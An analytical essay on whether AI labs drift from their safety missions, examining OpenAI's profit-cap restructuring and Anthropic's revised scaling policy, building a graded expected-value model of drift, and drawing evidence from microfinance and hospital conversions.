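In 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" subsidiary controlled by the non-profit. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI argued that it could not otherwise raise enough money to build AGI. Its opponents accept that building AI takes enormous sums. O'Brien (2026) observes in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that Elon Musk and Altman agreed on this during their 2026 court case. OpenAI had originally underestimated the cost, so taking investors' money was in itself an honest revision of its plan.

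The terms of the investment are more troubling. OpenAI's charter contains a "merge and assist" clause, meant to prevent a race, under which the company would stop competing with another developer that came close to building AGI safely first and would help it. According to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation, Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made the clause his main safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft, but discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. If so, OpenAI kept the clause in its charter while giving an investor the power to block it. Amodei now runs a rival company, but the story draws on notes he took while working at OpenAI, which are better evidence than a later recollection would be.

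Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI also tied money to the definition of AGI. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, discuss leaked documents under which OpenAI could not declare that it had reached AGI until its technology had generated $100 billion in profits. Microsoft would have no right to benefit from AGI, so it stood to gain from a late declaration. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold may reward delay and vagueness about what the models can do. They do not show that anyone acted on this incentive.

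Late in 2024, OpenAI raised another $6.6 billion. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the money would have turned into debt if the company had not restructured and removed the cap on profits. The company restructured in 2025, leaving the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the company, Microsoft with 27%, and employees and other investors with the rest.

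An invented example shows what removing a profit cap can do. With the cap, investors may take the first $100 billion of profit and the non-profit receives everything above that. Without the cap, the non-profit owns 26% of the company instead.

| Total profit | Non-profit's share with the cap | Non-profit's share with 26% ownership |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | About $35 billion |
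| $1,000 billion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

The non-profit does better as a shareholder than it would under the profit cap if OpenAI has ordinary success, but much worse if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, which is the case the cap was meant for. Since OpenAI was founded in the belief that AGI might transform the economy, giving up the cap was a substantial departure from its original plan, even if the non-profit's shares are worth a great deal.

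Gioino describes the restructuring as a loss of 74% of the non-profit's control, but her figures measure ownership. The foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors, so it could in principle still overrule the shareholders. How much that right protects safety depends on who sits on the board. According to insiders' accounts summarized by Tech Brew, Altman's allies now fill the board and the charter no longer guides what the company does.

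The restructuring drew attention to OpenAI's mission statement, which had changed several times since 2016. These are the main edits that Willison found.

| Tax filing for | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", help the world build safe AI, and share plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the promise to share plans and capabilities openly |
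| 2021 | Replaces helping the world to build safe AI with developing and deploying it |
| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the aim is AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Keeps only the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

Many critics focused on the removal of "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies the accountability of non-profits, wrote for The Fletcher School that OpenAI had dropped from the statement both its commitment to safety and its freedom from financial pressure. Gioino quotes his worry that this will make it hard to hold the boards accountable. The wording has some legal force because, as Willison explains, the tax authorities can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose.

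Yet "safely" was a recent addition. Willison's comparison shows it only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, not in every earlier filing as Gioino says, although the older versions mentioned "safe AI technology". OpenAI says it changed its words and approach to serve the same goal, and it still discusses safety on its website. It had described its mission in much the same words since its 2018 charter. The deletion is a poor guide to how the company treats safety, because adding the word in 2022 did not make its conduct safe.

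OpenAI's removal of the phrase about financial return is more significant, because its conduct had changed in that respect. The phrase stayed in the filings for years after the company took on profit-seeking investors, so anyone measuring drift by the mission statement alone would have noticed it about five years late.

Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued the company over its turn towards profit. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury took two hours to find that he had sued after the legal deadline, and that the judge accepted its finding and dismissed his claims on 18 May. She did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. Ray Seilie, a lawyer quoted in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), said that the case left unanswered the main question of how far a non-profit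 may restructure after making promises to donors and the public. Musk, who owns a competing AI company, said he would appeal.

Removing the cap on profits would be the hardest of OpenAI's changes to undo. The company can assign more chips to safety research next quarter or publish its next system card on time, but to restore the cap it would have to persuade shareholders to give up future profits or buy them out at a price that reflects those profits.

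### Core commitments

A lab can weaken its central promises by breaking them, interpreting them generously, or rewriting them. Anthropic rewrote its best-known promise in public, so anyone can compare the versions.

Anthropic published its first RSP in September 2023. The policy used "if-then" commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level (ASL). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

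Anthropic made smaller concessions before the large one. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. In May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the same month it first applied the standard to its models. The threats excluded from the standard had previously included only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. They now included all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the standard was mainly about many users getting round a model's safeguards. The argument is reasonable up to a point, but a company that relaxes a standard in the month it has to meet it should expect suspicion.

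Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went much further. In earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

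The difference is clearest for the most advanced systems the policy considers, such as a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that neither users nor thieves, even with the backing of a powerful state, could use it to cause a catastrophe. For its own part, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, central records of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It does not promise that this work will make the model safe enough, and says it cannot guarantee that alone.

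Some commitments to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that could speed up AI research to the degree just described.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
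| All competitors with such models can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good overall |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Anthropic is in a close race and at least one competitor has weak safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

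The last row follows from the other three and describes the situation that people worried about an AI race fear most. In that situation, Anthropic would have to publish its reasons for going ahead. If those reasons relied heavily on the dangers that other developers were creating anyway, both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, would have to approve.

The new version also adds duties. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must examine a fuller version and publish an opinion. Anthropic also sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it says these are not "hard commitments". About once a year, a third party will check whether Anthropic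 has followed its own procedures. The policy also bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns.

Anthropic's announcement (2026) is fairly candid about why the company changed course. Anthropic says the old policy led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But tests of dangerous capabilities were less decisive than the company had expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but didn't prove that it was high. Governments also moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that security against the most capable states is "currently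 not possible".

Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace, while it would lose its ability to do safety research on the latest models. The world might then be more dangerous than if Anthropic had continued. The company adds that it could have kept its old promise in name by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

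Even without the new incentives, the founders might have accepted much of this change. Promising security that nobody can provide makes little sense, and detailed lists of safeguards for future models could easily prove wrong. The original pause was also less absolute than many people believed, because earlier versions allowed the lab to relax the safeguards if other developers went ahead without similar ones.

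Dropping the general commitment to pause is harder to defend as revision. Careless competitors were a foreseeable problem in 2023, and Anthropic says it recognised then that it probably could not provide some of the later safeguards alone. Its founders could have concluded that the company might one day have to stop. Anthropic also concedes in the new policy that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful rivals continue, "has not yet arisen". Changing the promise in advance is more honest than breaking it later, but it also removes the constraint before the company has found out what it would lose by obeying it.

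Version 3.0 is part revision and part drift, and the drift in the written policy is large. Its effect on conduct will depend on whether Anthropic reaches a point where the old policy would have required it to stop and the new one does not. The text is easy to change. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic had issued four further versions by 8 July 2026. It could restore the pause just as quickly, but outsiders now have less reason to believe that a restored pause would last.

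OpenAI left its compute pledge in place but, according to Kahn's sources, did not deliver on it. The public learned of the dispute over chips only after the team had collapsed. Anthropic changed its promise and explained why, so its employees, customers and critics could respond at once. A weaker commitment is still weaker when a lab announces it openly, but the announcement makes drift easier to detect and oppose.

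### Whether any lab has abandoned its mission

Dissolving a safety team or deleting words about safety does not prove that a lab has abandoned its mission, since the lab could still cancel a profitable launch because of what another safety team found. A single costly decision made for safety shows that the lab had not abandoned its mission at that time. Proof of abandonment would require a series of serious conflicts between safety and money in which the lab chose money every time.

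Suppose that a lab that has partly drifted puts safety first in 30% of conflicts between safety and money, and one that has abandoned its mission never does. An observer who initially thinks the two equally likely should put the chance of abandonment at about 86% after seeing money win five times in a row, and at about 97% after ten. This assumes that the observer sees a fair sample. In practice, an angry employee is more likely to tell a journalist about a safety team that lost an argument than about a launch that the company quietly delayed. Five published defeats for safety are therefore much weaker evidence of abandonment than five defeats in conflicts picked at random from the company's files.

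Those files would be the best evidence. Investigators could look for launches that safety staff opposed and count how many the company delayed, changed or cancelled. They could also compare how often managers approved compute requests from safety teams and from product teams. If nobody could name a time in several years when the company had given anything up because of a safety objection, the case for abandonment would be strong.

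Anthropic has not reached that point, as its loss of the Pentagon contract shows. But that dispute was about military use and surveillance, so it is not evidence of whether Anthropic would pause in a race.

OpenAI's drift is harder to judge. In Tech Brew's summary, the company has closed most of its safety teams, and when the New Yorker asked to speak to its researchers on existential safety, a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman said that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". But the company also paused some of its training in 2026 after its security incidents. Congress was asking questions, and a business that cared only about its reputation might have done the same, so the pauses are weaker evidence of commitment than a sacrifice made without outside pressure. The pauses still slowed OpenAI in a close race. The public evidence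 indicates that OpenAI has drifted a long way, and further than Anthropic, but it does not show that safety has stopped affecting what the company does.

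## From a single probability to a distribution over degrees of drift

Founders who consider only loyalty or abandonment when deciding whether to start a lab leave out outcomes like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have drifted without clearly abandoning their missions. In the graded model, a lab can end up anywhere between loyalty and abandonment, and the founders assign a probability and a value to each degree of drift.

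### The graded model

The degree of drift, d, can take any value from 0 (loyal) to 1 (abandonment), but five points are enough to show how the model works. At 0.25, the lab has relaxed some commitments but will still delay a profitable launch over a serious safety objection. At 0.5, its managers choose safety in about half of the costly conflicts between safety and profit. At 0.75, they do so only occasionally.

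The founders then divide 100% of probability among the points. The result is a probability distribution, and it replaces the single probability p of the binary model. They also need a value function, V(d), which gives the value of a lab at each degree of drift, compared as before with not founding it. The expected value, written E[V(d)], now has five terms:

E[V(d)] = P(0) × V(0) + P(0.25) × V(0.25) + P(0.5) × V(0.5) + P(0.75) × V(0.75) + P(1) × V(1).

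If the three middle probabilities are zero, the formula shrinks to the binary one.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the founders give their lab a 20% chance of staying loyal, a 35% chance of ending at a drift of 0.25, a 25% chance of ending at 0.5, a 10% chance of 0.75, and a 10% chance of 1. They value a loyal lab at +10 and an abandoned one at −10.

In a binary model, if any drift counts as abandonment, p is 80% and the expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. If only outright abandonment counts, p is 10% and the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = +8. The 14-unit difference comes entirely from whether the 70% chance of partial drift counts as abandonment.

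To use the graded model, they have to decide what a partly drifted lab is worth. The table shows three possible value functions. All start at +10 and end at −10, but they fall at different rates in between.

| Degree of drift, d | Probability | V = 10 − 20d | V = 10 − 20d² | V = 10 − 20√d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| 0.25 | 35% | +5 | +8.75 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0 | +5 | −4.14 |
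| 0.75 | 10% | −5 | −1.25 | −7.32 |
| 1 | 10% | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Expected value | | +2.25 | +5.19 | −0.77 |

Multiplying each value by its probability gives these sums:

- For V = 10 − 20d: 2 + 1.75 + 0 − 0.5 − 1 = +2.25.
- For V = 10 − 20d²: 2 + 3.06 + 1.25 − 0.13 − 1 = about +5.19.
- For V = 10 − 20√d: 2 + 0 − 1.04 − 0.73 − 1 = about −0.77.

Three founders could therefore agree on every probability, and on the value of a lab that keeps its mission and of one that abandons it, and still disagree about whether to found the lab because they differ on how much harm the early stages of drift do.

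### When the average is enough

The mean degree of drift in the example is 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3875. If V is a straight line, each step of drift lowers V by the same amount however far the lab has already drifted, so the founders need only the mean to calculate the expected value. The formula gives 10 − 20 × 0.3875 = +2.25, the same result as the five-line sum.

A binary model with p set to 38.75% gives the same answer, since 0.6125 × 10 − 0.3875 × 10 = +2.25. Someone who believes that V is a straight line can therefore keep the binary model, as long as p is the average degree of drift. That average is almost four times the 10% chance of abandonment and less than half the 80% chance of any drift. Founders who ask themselves "how likely are we to betray the mission?" are probably estimating one of those two chances instead.

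### Jensen's inequality

When V is curved, two prospects with the same mean drift can have different expected values. A lab that is certain to end at 0.25 has the same mean drift as a gamble with a 75% chance of full loyalty and a 25% chance of abandonment. The gamble is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = +5, while the certain outcome is worth V(0.25), which may be higher or lower.

With V = 10 − 20d², the lab that is certain to drift a little is worth +8.75, so it is better than the gamble. This function is concave, so its graph bends downwards. Early drift lowers the lab's value only slightly, and each further increase lowers it more. With V = 10 − 20√d, the same lab is worth 0, so the gamble is better. This function is convex, so most of the loss comes early, and each further increase in drift lowers the value less.

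Jensen's inequality is the general rule behind these comparisons. If V is concave, the expected value of a gamble is never more than the value of getting its mean for certain:

E[V(d)] ≤ V(E[d]).

A binary model with the same mean drift replaces each partly drifted outcome with a gamble between loyalty and abandonment. For instance, the 35% chance of ending at 0.25 becomes an extra 26.25% chance of loyalty and an extra 8.75% chance of abandonment. If V is concave, these replacements lower the expected value, so the binary model is too pessimistic, giving +2.25 when the correct value is +5.19. If V is convex, they raise the expected value and the model is too optimistic. It still gives +2.25, but the correct value is −0.77, so founders who relied on it would start a lab they should not.

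Founders can also make the opposite mistake of valuing only their best guess of how far the lab will drift, here 0.3875, instead of the whole distribution. With the concave function, this gives about +7.00, which is too high because it ignores the small chance of a very bad outcome. With the convex function, it gives about −2.45, which is too low because it ignores the chance of full loyalty. For each function, the true expected value lies between this figure and the binary one, because a real distribution is more spread out than a single guess and less spread out than a gamble between the two extremes.

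### Safety reasons for each shape

The right curve depends on how a lab's safeguards work together. Suppose a lab has two checks on a dangerous model, tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and either one is enough to catch the problem. If drift gives each check a probability d of failing, and they fail independently, both fail with probability d². At a drift of 0.25, that is about 6%. If a lab is worth +10 with at least one working check and −10 with none, the value function is 10 − 20d². Redundant safeguards are therefore a reason to expect a concave curve, because a little drift is unlikely to disable all of them.

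Other safeguards work only together. To keep criminals from misusing a model, a lab must both refuse their requests and stop them from stealing the model's weights. If each protection independently holds with probability 1 − d, both hold with probability (1 − d)², which is about 56% at a drift of 0.25. The value function is then −10 + 20(1 − d)², which is convex. With the probabilities in the example, the expected value is about −0.69, close to the result for the square-root curve. Influence over rivals could also produce a convex curve if other companies stop following a lab's example the first time it breaks a promise.

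The independence assumption matters in both cases. If a lab saves money by cutting one team that runs both the tests and the monitoring, the two checks will tend to fail together. If they always fail together, two checks are no better than one, and the curve becomes a straight line.

Safeguards may also fail altogether past some threshold of drift. A lab that spends half of what is needed to keep out a determined thief, for example, may get no protection from that thief at all. Suppose the lab is worth +10 if its commitment to security stays above the necessary minimum and −10 if it falls below. If the threshold lies between a drift of 0.5 and 0.75, the lab fails in the two worst outcomes, which have a combined probability of 20%, and the expected value is +6. If the threshold lies between 0.25 and 0.5, the probability of failure is 45% and the expected value is +1. A binary model is exactly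 right in this case, provided that p is the probability of crossing the threshold.

Founders will rarely know where the threshold is, so the expected value of the lab falls gradually with drift instead of dropping all at once. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, a lab at 0.25 has a 25% chance of having crossed it and a lab at 0.5 has a 50% chance. The value function is then the straight line 10 − 20d. The curve is concave if the threshold probably lies near the far end, and convex if it probably lies near the start. The linear, concave and convex functions in the table imply a 25%, about 6% and 50% chance that a lab at 0.25 has already lost its protection. Founders may find these percentages easier to argue about than the shape of a curve, and they can get evidence on some of them, for example by paying experts to attack their systems under different levels of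 protection.

The shape of the distribution also affects which precautions are worth most. The next table shows how much the expected value rises if the founders can shift 10 percentage points of probability.

| What the founders prevent | Straight line | Concave, 10 − 20d² | Convex, 10 − 20√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first slip (0.25 becomes 0) | +0.50 | +0.13 | +1.00 |
| Final abandonment (1 becomes 0.75) | +0.50 | +0.88 | +0.27 |

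With the convex curve, preventing first slips raises the expected value from −0.77 to +0.23, so the lab becomes worth founding. Preventing the same amount of abandonment leaves the expected value below zero. Founders who believe in the convex curve should therefore focus on rules that are hard to bend from the first day, while those who believe in the concave curve should care more about a last resort, such as a trust that can replace the board. All of these functions keep falling as drift grows, though some arguments imply that V falls and then rises again.

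### Microfinance charities that became banks

The founders still need a probability for each degree of drift. Their own estimates are biased, but they can check them against what happened to other organisations when commercial pressure increased. Researchers have looked in some detail at microfinance charities that became banks and non-profit hospitals that became for-profit. A change of legal status is not itself drift, but it has a date, so researchers can compare how an organisation behaved before and after it.

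*From NGOs to banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2016) followed 66 microfinance charities that became shareholder-owned lenders, using data from 1993 to 2011. It compared each lender's costs, interest rates and profits in the seven years after converting with a prediction, based on its years as a charity, of how they would have developed without the conversion. The interest that lenders earned on their loans fell from 39.5% to 33.6% a year, so borrowers paid less, and the paper attributes 3.9 percentage points of that fall to the conversion. Afterwards, at least half of the lenders no longer used any donations or subsidised funds.

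The average loan grew from $566 to $1,368, with a jump in the year of conversion and the year after. Loan size alone is an ambiguous sign of drift, and D'Espallier and colleagues could not tell whether the lenders had dropped poor clients. They chose not to compare these lenders with ones that stayed charities, because the decision to convert may itself be what makes converting lenders different.

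Other researchers did use comparison groups. D'Espallier and colleagues describe a study in which Chahine and Tannir matched 68 converted lenders with 68 similar unconverted ones. The converted lenders had more borrowers and larger loans. Sherpa (2025) used a similar matching method in Nepal, along with qualitative evidence. He found that profitability fell at first and later rose, while the number of clients and the size of loans both grew. He interprets this as mission drift, but the same ambiguity applies.

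The clearest evidence about who got the loans comes from Women's World Banking, which worried that private capital might dilute the fight against poverty. It compared 27 converted lenders with 25 that had not converted. According to MicroCapital, the average share of women among the converted lenders' clients fell from 88% to 60% in the five years after conversion, and these lenders' loans were two to three times as large as the other group's.

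Even this is hard to translate into a degree of drift. If lending to no women counts as abandonment, the fall from 88% women to 60% is a drift of about 0.32 (28/88). But a lender that grew from 100 clients to 150 during that fall would serve 90 women instead of 88. That lender has drifted if its mission was to lend mainly to women, but not if its mission was to reach as many poor women as possible.

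An average also doesn't show how the drift was distributed. The average could have fallen from 88% to 60% because all 27 lenders drifted partway, each falling to 60%, or because 18 stayed at 88% while the other nine came close to abandonment, falling to 4%. The difference would not matter with a straight value function, but it would with a curved one, so founders who borrow only the average from such a study again face the problem that Jensen's inequality describes. D'Espallier and colleagues report how the better and worse performers fared on costs and profits, but for loan size they give only the mean and the median.

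Some evidence indicates that legal form matters less than these results suggest. Mersland and Strøm, cited by D'Espallier and colleagues, compared 132 microfinance charities with 68 shareholder-owned lenders and found the charities no more socially oriented. Many of those companies had probably never been charities, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of conversion, but it gives founders some reason not to treat a for-profit form as proof of drift.

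### Hospitals that became for-profit

Hospital researchers can measure something closer to harm. *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?* (Picone, Chou and Sloan, 2002) studied 73,503 hospital stays by elderly Americans between 1984 and 1995, including stays at 133 government or non-profit hospitals that became for-profit. It compared each hospital with itself at least five years before the conversion, and adjusted for patients' age, health and other characteristics.

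One to two years after a conversion, patients were about 9 percentage points more likely to die within a year of admission. By the third year the difference had disappeared. When Picone and colleagues compared hospitals within the same area, without adjusting for each hospital separately, the rise was about 12 points, and 5 remained after the third year. They found no such rise at 81 hospitals that changed in the other direction, which makes it less likely that the upheaval of changing owners caused it. Staffing and pay fell around the time of the conversion and then partly recovered. They suggest that new managers cut too deeply in pursuit of profit and eased the cuts when they saw the results.

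A rise of 9 points is very large, but the estimate is based on only about 200 hospital stays one to two years after a conversion. The standard error is 3.8 points, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 17 points.

By contrast, a much larger 2014 study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha found that conversion went with better finances but no difference in quality, mortality or the share of poor and minority patients, as reported in The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* According to Healthcare Dive, the study compared 237 hospitals that converted in the 2000s, with 1.8 million patients, to 631 that did not. Profit margins improved by 2.2% at the converting hospitals and by 0.4% at the others. Jha concluded that worrying about a hospital's profit status was "a distraction", according to Harvard Gazette's *Hospitals converting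 to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014).

That conclusion may have been too quick, because hospitals do not convert at random. Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024) point out in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders* that most convert after long financial trouble. A decline in care after conversion may therefore have begun earlier, and an improvement may be due to the new owners' money. Herpfer and his colleagues used differences in state law to separate the effect of the profit motive from these other causes. Some states require the attorney general or another agency to approve a conversion, which makes conversions rarer for reasons that have little to do with any particular hospital. Their data cover 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, of which 509 converted.

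They found that for-profit status reduced emergency-room spending and the treatment of patients on Medicaid. Medicaid is the public insurance for people with low incomes, and it pays hospitals less than private insurers do. Converted hospitals offered fewer social services and more beds for profitable surgery. Nearby non-profit hospitals then had to treat more emergency patients. A simpler comparison also showed lower patient satisfaction after conversion. The researchers found no connection between conversion and local death rates.

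The direction of these changes is more credible than their size. Herpfer and colleagues estimate that a given increase in the likelihood of being for-profit cut emergency spending by $55,000 per bed, but average spending was about $40,000, so a typical hospital could not have cut that much. They explain that their method measures the effect at hospitals whose conversion depended on the law. Many of these were probably in serious financial difficulty, and the effect there may be unusually strong.

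Together, the hospital studies suggest moderate drift that varies considerably by activity. Converted hospitals kept treating emergencies and poor patients, but did less of the work that lost money. Findings on whether more of their patients died vary with the period studied and the method used. If an AI lab drifted similarly, it would keep the safety work that customers pay for, such as making products reliable, and cut back on the work that benefits people outside the company.

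### How far the comparison holds for AI labs

Founders can't copy a distribution from either group of studies, but both are evidence against putting all the probability on no drift or complete drift, because most of the measured changes are partial and some are improvements. The studies also give reason to doubt a founder who is almost sure that outside money will change nothing, since converted lenders made much larger loans and converted hospitals earned higher margins in nearly every study.

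The comparison could make founders too optimistic, because banks and hospitals operate under rules that limit how far they can drift. Herpfer and colleagues argue that the tax code is much of the reason non-profit hospitals keep to their mission. To keep its tax exemption, a hospital has to run an emergency room open to everyone and treat patients on public insurance, and these are among the services that shrink after conversion. Herpfer told the Darden School of Business that once one allows for the tax benefits, the difference between the two kinds of hospital "looks like a wash". AI founders who rely on their own good intentions have no similar financial incentive to keep to their mission.

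The kind of harm also differs. A hospital that cuts too many nurses can see its death rate rise and limit the damage by hiring some back, as the hospitals that Picone and colleagues studied may have done. A lab that weakens its preparations against a catastrophe may see no bad result for years, so it gets little feedback that would lead it to correct the mistake. If the catastrophe comes, it may be too late to do so.

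On the other hand, the studies could make founders too pessimistic. Most of the hospitals converted in desperation, and many then joined larger for-profit chains. Herpfer and colleagues found that 57% were independent before conversion but only 17% afterwards. Conversion also made hospitals much less likely to have a doctor on the board. A lab that takes investors' money while growing fast may keep its original leaders and have more power to set terms. DeepMind's sale to Google is more like a hospital takeover than Anthropic's fund-raising is. Microfinance charities are a better match for a lab that wants capital to grow, although a lender that needs a few million dollars faces much less pressure than a lab that needs billions.

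AI labs with a safety mission are the most relevant cases, but there are too few of them to give reliable frequencies. They also share founders, investors and a single boom, so two labs that drift in the same direction may be little more informative than one. A sensible founder would start from these labs, use the lenders and hospitals to check that the spread is wide enough, and then test whether the decision holds under a less favourable distribution. In the example, moving 10 percentage points of probability from full loyalty to abandonment lowers the expected value by 2 units whatever the shape of the curve, to +3.19 for the concave curve, +0.25 for the straight line and −2.77 for the convex curve. Founders who believe in the concave curve could therefore still go ahead after an error of that size, but the straight line leaves almost no margin.

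### The objection that the numbers are guesses

The binary model needs three numbers: p, V(loyal) and V(abandoned). The five-point version of the graded model needs nine: four probabilities, from which the fifth follows, and five values. A critic can fairly say that nobody knows the six extra numbers and that an answer such as +2.25 looks far more exact than it is. The extra numbers also give founders more room to deceive themselves, because anyone who wants to start a lab can get an answer in favour of it by choosing a concave curve and moving a little probability towards the loyal end.

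But the binary model implicitly relies on guesses for the same six numbers, and its guesses are rather extreme. If its user thinks a lab must either stay loyal to its mission or abandon it, the probability of every outcome in between is zero. If its user accepts that partial drift is possible, the values at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are all −10 or all +10, depending on whether partial drift counts as abandonment or as loyalty.

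This reply shows that the binary model is no less speculative than the graded model, but not that the graded model gives better answers. Biased founders may do worse with nine numbers than with three, because a cruder model is harder to adjust toward the answer they want. They can reduce this risk by writing down their probabilities before they speak to investors, and by asking somebody with no stake in the lab to choose the value function.

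The founders may not need to estimate the value of every outcome precisely. As long as a partly drifted lab is no better than a loyal one and no worse than an abandoned one, the expected value in the example must lie between −6 and +8, the results of the two binary calculations. If both results were positive, the founders could go ahead without discussing partial drift. Because one is negative, they have to discuss it, and they should focus on the outcome at 0.25, which is the most likely. Suppose they agree that a lab at 0.5 is worth 0 and one at 0.75 is worth −5, but disagree about a lab at 0.25. If x is the value of that lab, the expected value is 2 + 0.35x + 0 − 0.5 − 1, which is positive whenever x is above about −1.4. The founders therefore only need to judge whether a lab that has relaxed a few of its commitments leaves the world appreciably worse off than if they had never founded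 it.

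## Comparing a partly drifted lab with its likely replacement

Whether a partly drifted lab leaves the world worse off depends on what would have existed in its place. Defenders of such a lab often argue that if the founders had not started it, its engineers, capital, chips and customers would have gone to a company that cared less about safety. If so, the lab can fall short of its mission and still do good, as long as it is better than that replacement.

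The argument makes four claims:

- Without the lab, most of its talent, capital and customers would have gone to rivals.
- Those rivals would have been less careful.
- The lab stays more careful than they are even after some drift.
- The gain from this is larger than the entry cost.

Comparing Anthropic's conduct with OpenAI's can support the two claims about carefulness, but it can't show how much of OpenAI's business Anthropic took over or how Anthropic's arrival affected the race.

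### Displacement share

In an online discussion of the harm AI companies do, one commenter guessed that Anthropic's effect on the future is −75 per dollar spent, if the average company's is −100. The commenter thought that Anthropic made things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control was a little less likely to kill everyone. These figures are only a guess, but they are enough to work out what must be true for the replacement argument to hold.

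The displacement share, s, is the fraction of the new lab's activity that replaces a rival's activity rather than adding to the total. For each dollar the lab spends, it does 75 units of harm and prevents 100 × s units that rivals would have done. Its net effect per dollar is −75 + 100s, which is positive only if s exceeds 75%. If drift raises the lab's harm from 75 to 90 units per dollar, s must exceed 90%.

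| Displacement share | Net effect, lab at −75 | Net effect, lab at −90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −25 | −40 |
| 75% | 0 | −15 |
| 80% | +5 | −10 |
| 90% | +15 | 0 |
| 100% | +25 | +10 |

In every row, a dollar spent by the lab does less harm than a dollar spent by a rival. But founding the lab does good in only some rows, because any of its activity that doesn't displace a rival's adds harm.

The value function of the graded model is therefore V(d) = 100s − h(d), where s is the displacement share and h(d) is the harm the lab does per dollar at a degree of drift d. A higher displacement share raises the lab's value by the same amount at every degree of drift. Suppose founders think their lab has a 60% chance of staying at −75 and a 40% chance of ending at −90. The expected harm is 81 units per dollar, so the displacement share must be above 81% for the lab to have positive expected value. If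 the share is 80%, founders who ignore drift expect a gain of 5 units per dollar, while those who allow for it expect a loss of 1.

There are two reasons to be careful with the figure of −75. It may already account for some of the harm Anthropic prevents at other companies, in which case the formula counts that benefit twice. The commenter also saw a substantial chance, though below 50%, that Anthropic is the worst company, because its reputation for safety may reassure people who would otherwise demand good regulation. If its true effect is −110, even complete displacement leaves a loss of 10 units per dollar.

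### What a new lab displaces

Nobody has measured a displacement share for an AI lab, and it probably differs for staff, money, chips and customers.

The share of the lab's work that would otherwise have been done at other labs should be high for experienced researchers, at least at first, because few people know how to train a frontier model. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026), a commentator's essay on Anthropic, reports that roughly fourteen researchers followed Dario Amodei out of OpenAI. OpenAI lost their work when they left. But a lab with a safety mission also attracts people who would refuse to work for an ordinary AI company, and their work adds to the total done across all labs.

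If the people who leave to found a lab are the ones who argued for caution, their old company, now a rival, will probably become less careful. The founders may later point to that carelessness as proof that the world needed their lab, although they helped to cause it. They should compare their lab with OpenAI as it would have been if they had stayed. That OpenAI might have been more careful than the one they left, but it might also have been faster, since several of them were among its most productive researchers.

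The displacement share is harder to judge for investment. Dubach reports that Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021. Some of it came from wealthy people who shared the founders' worries about AI and might not have backed another lab. Amazon had committed about $8 billion by 2026, and without Anthropic it would more plausibly have looked for another AI partner. The displacement share may therefore have risen as Anthropic turned from sympathetic donors and investors to ordinary investors, who are also the most likely to press it to drift.

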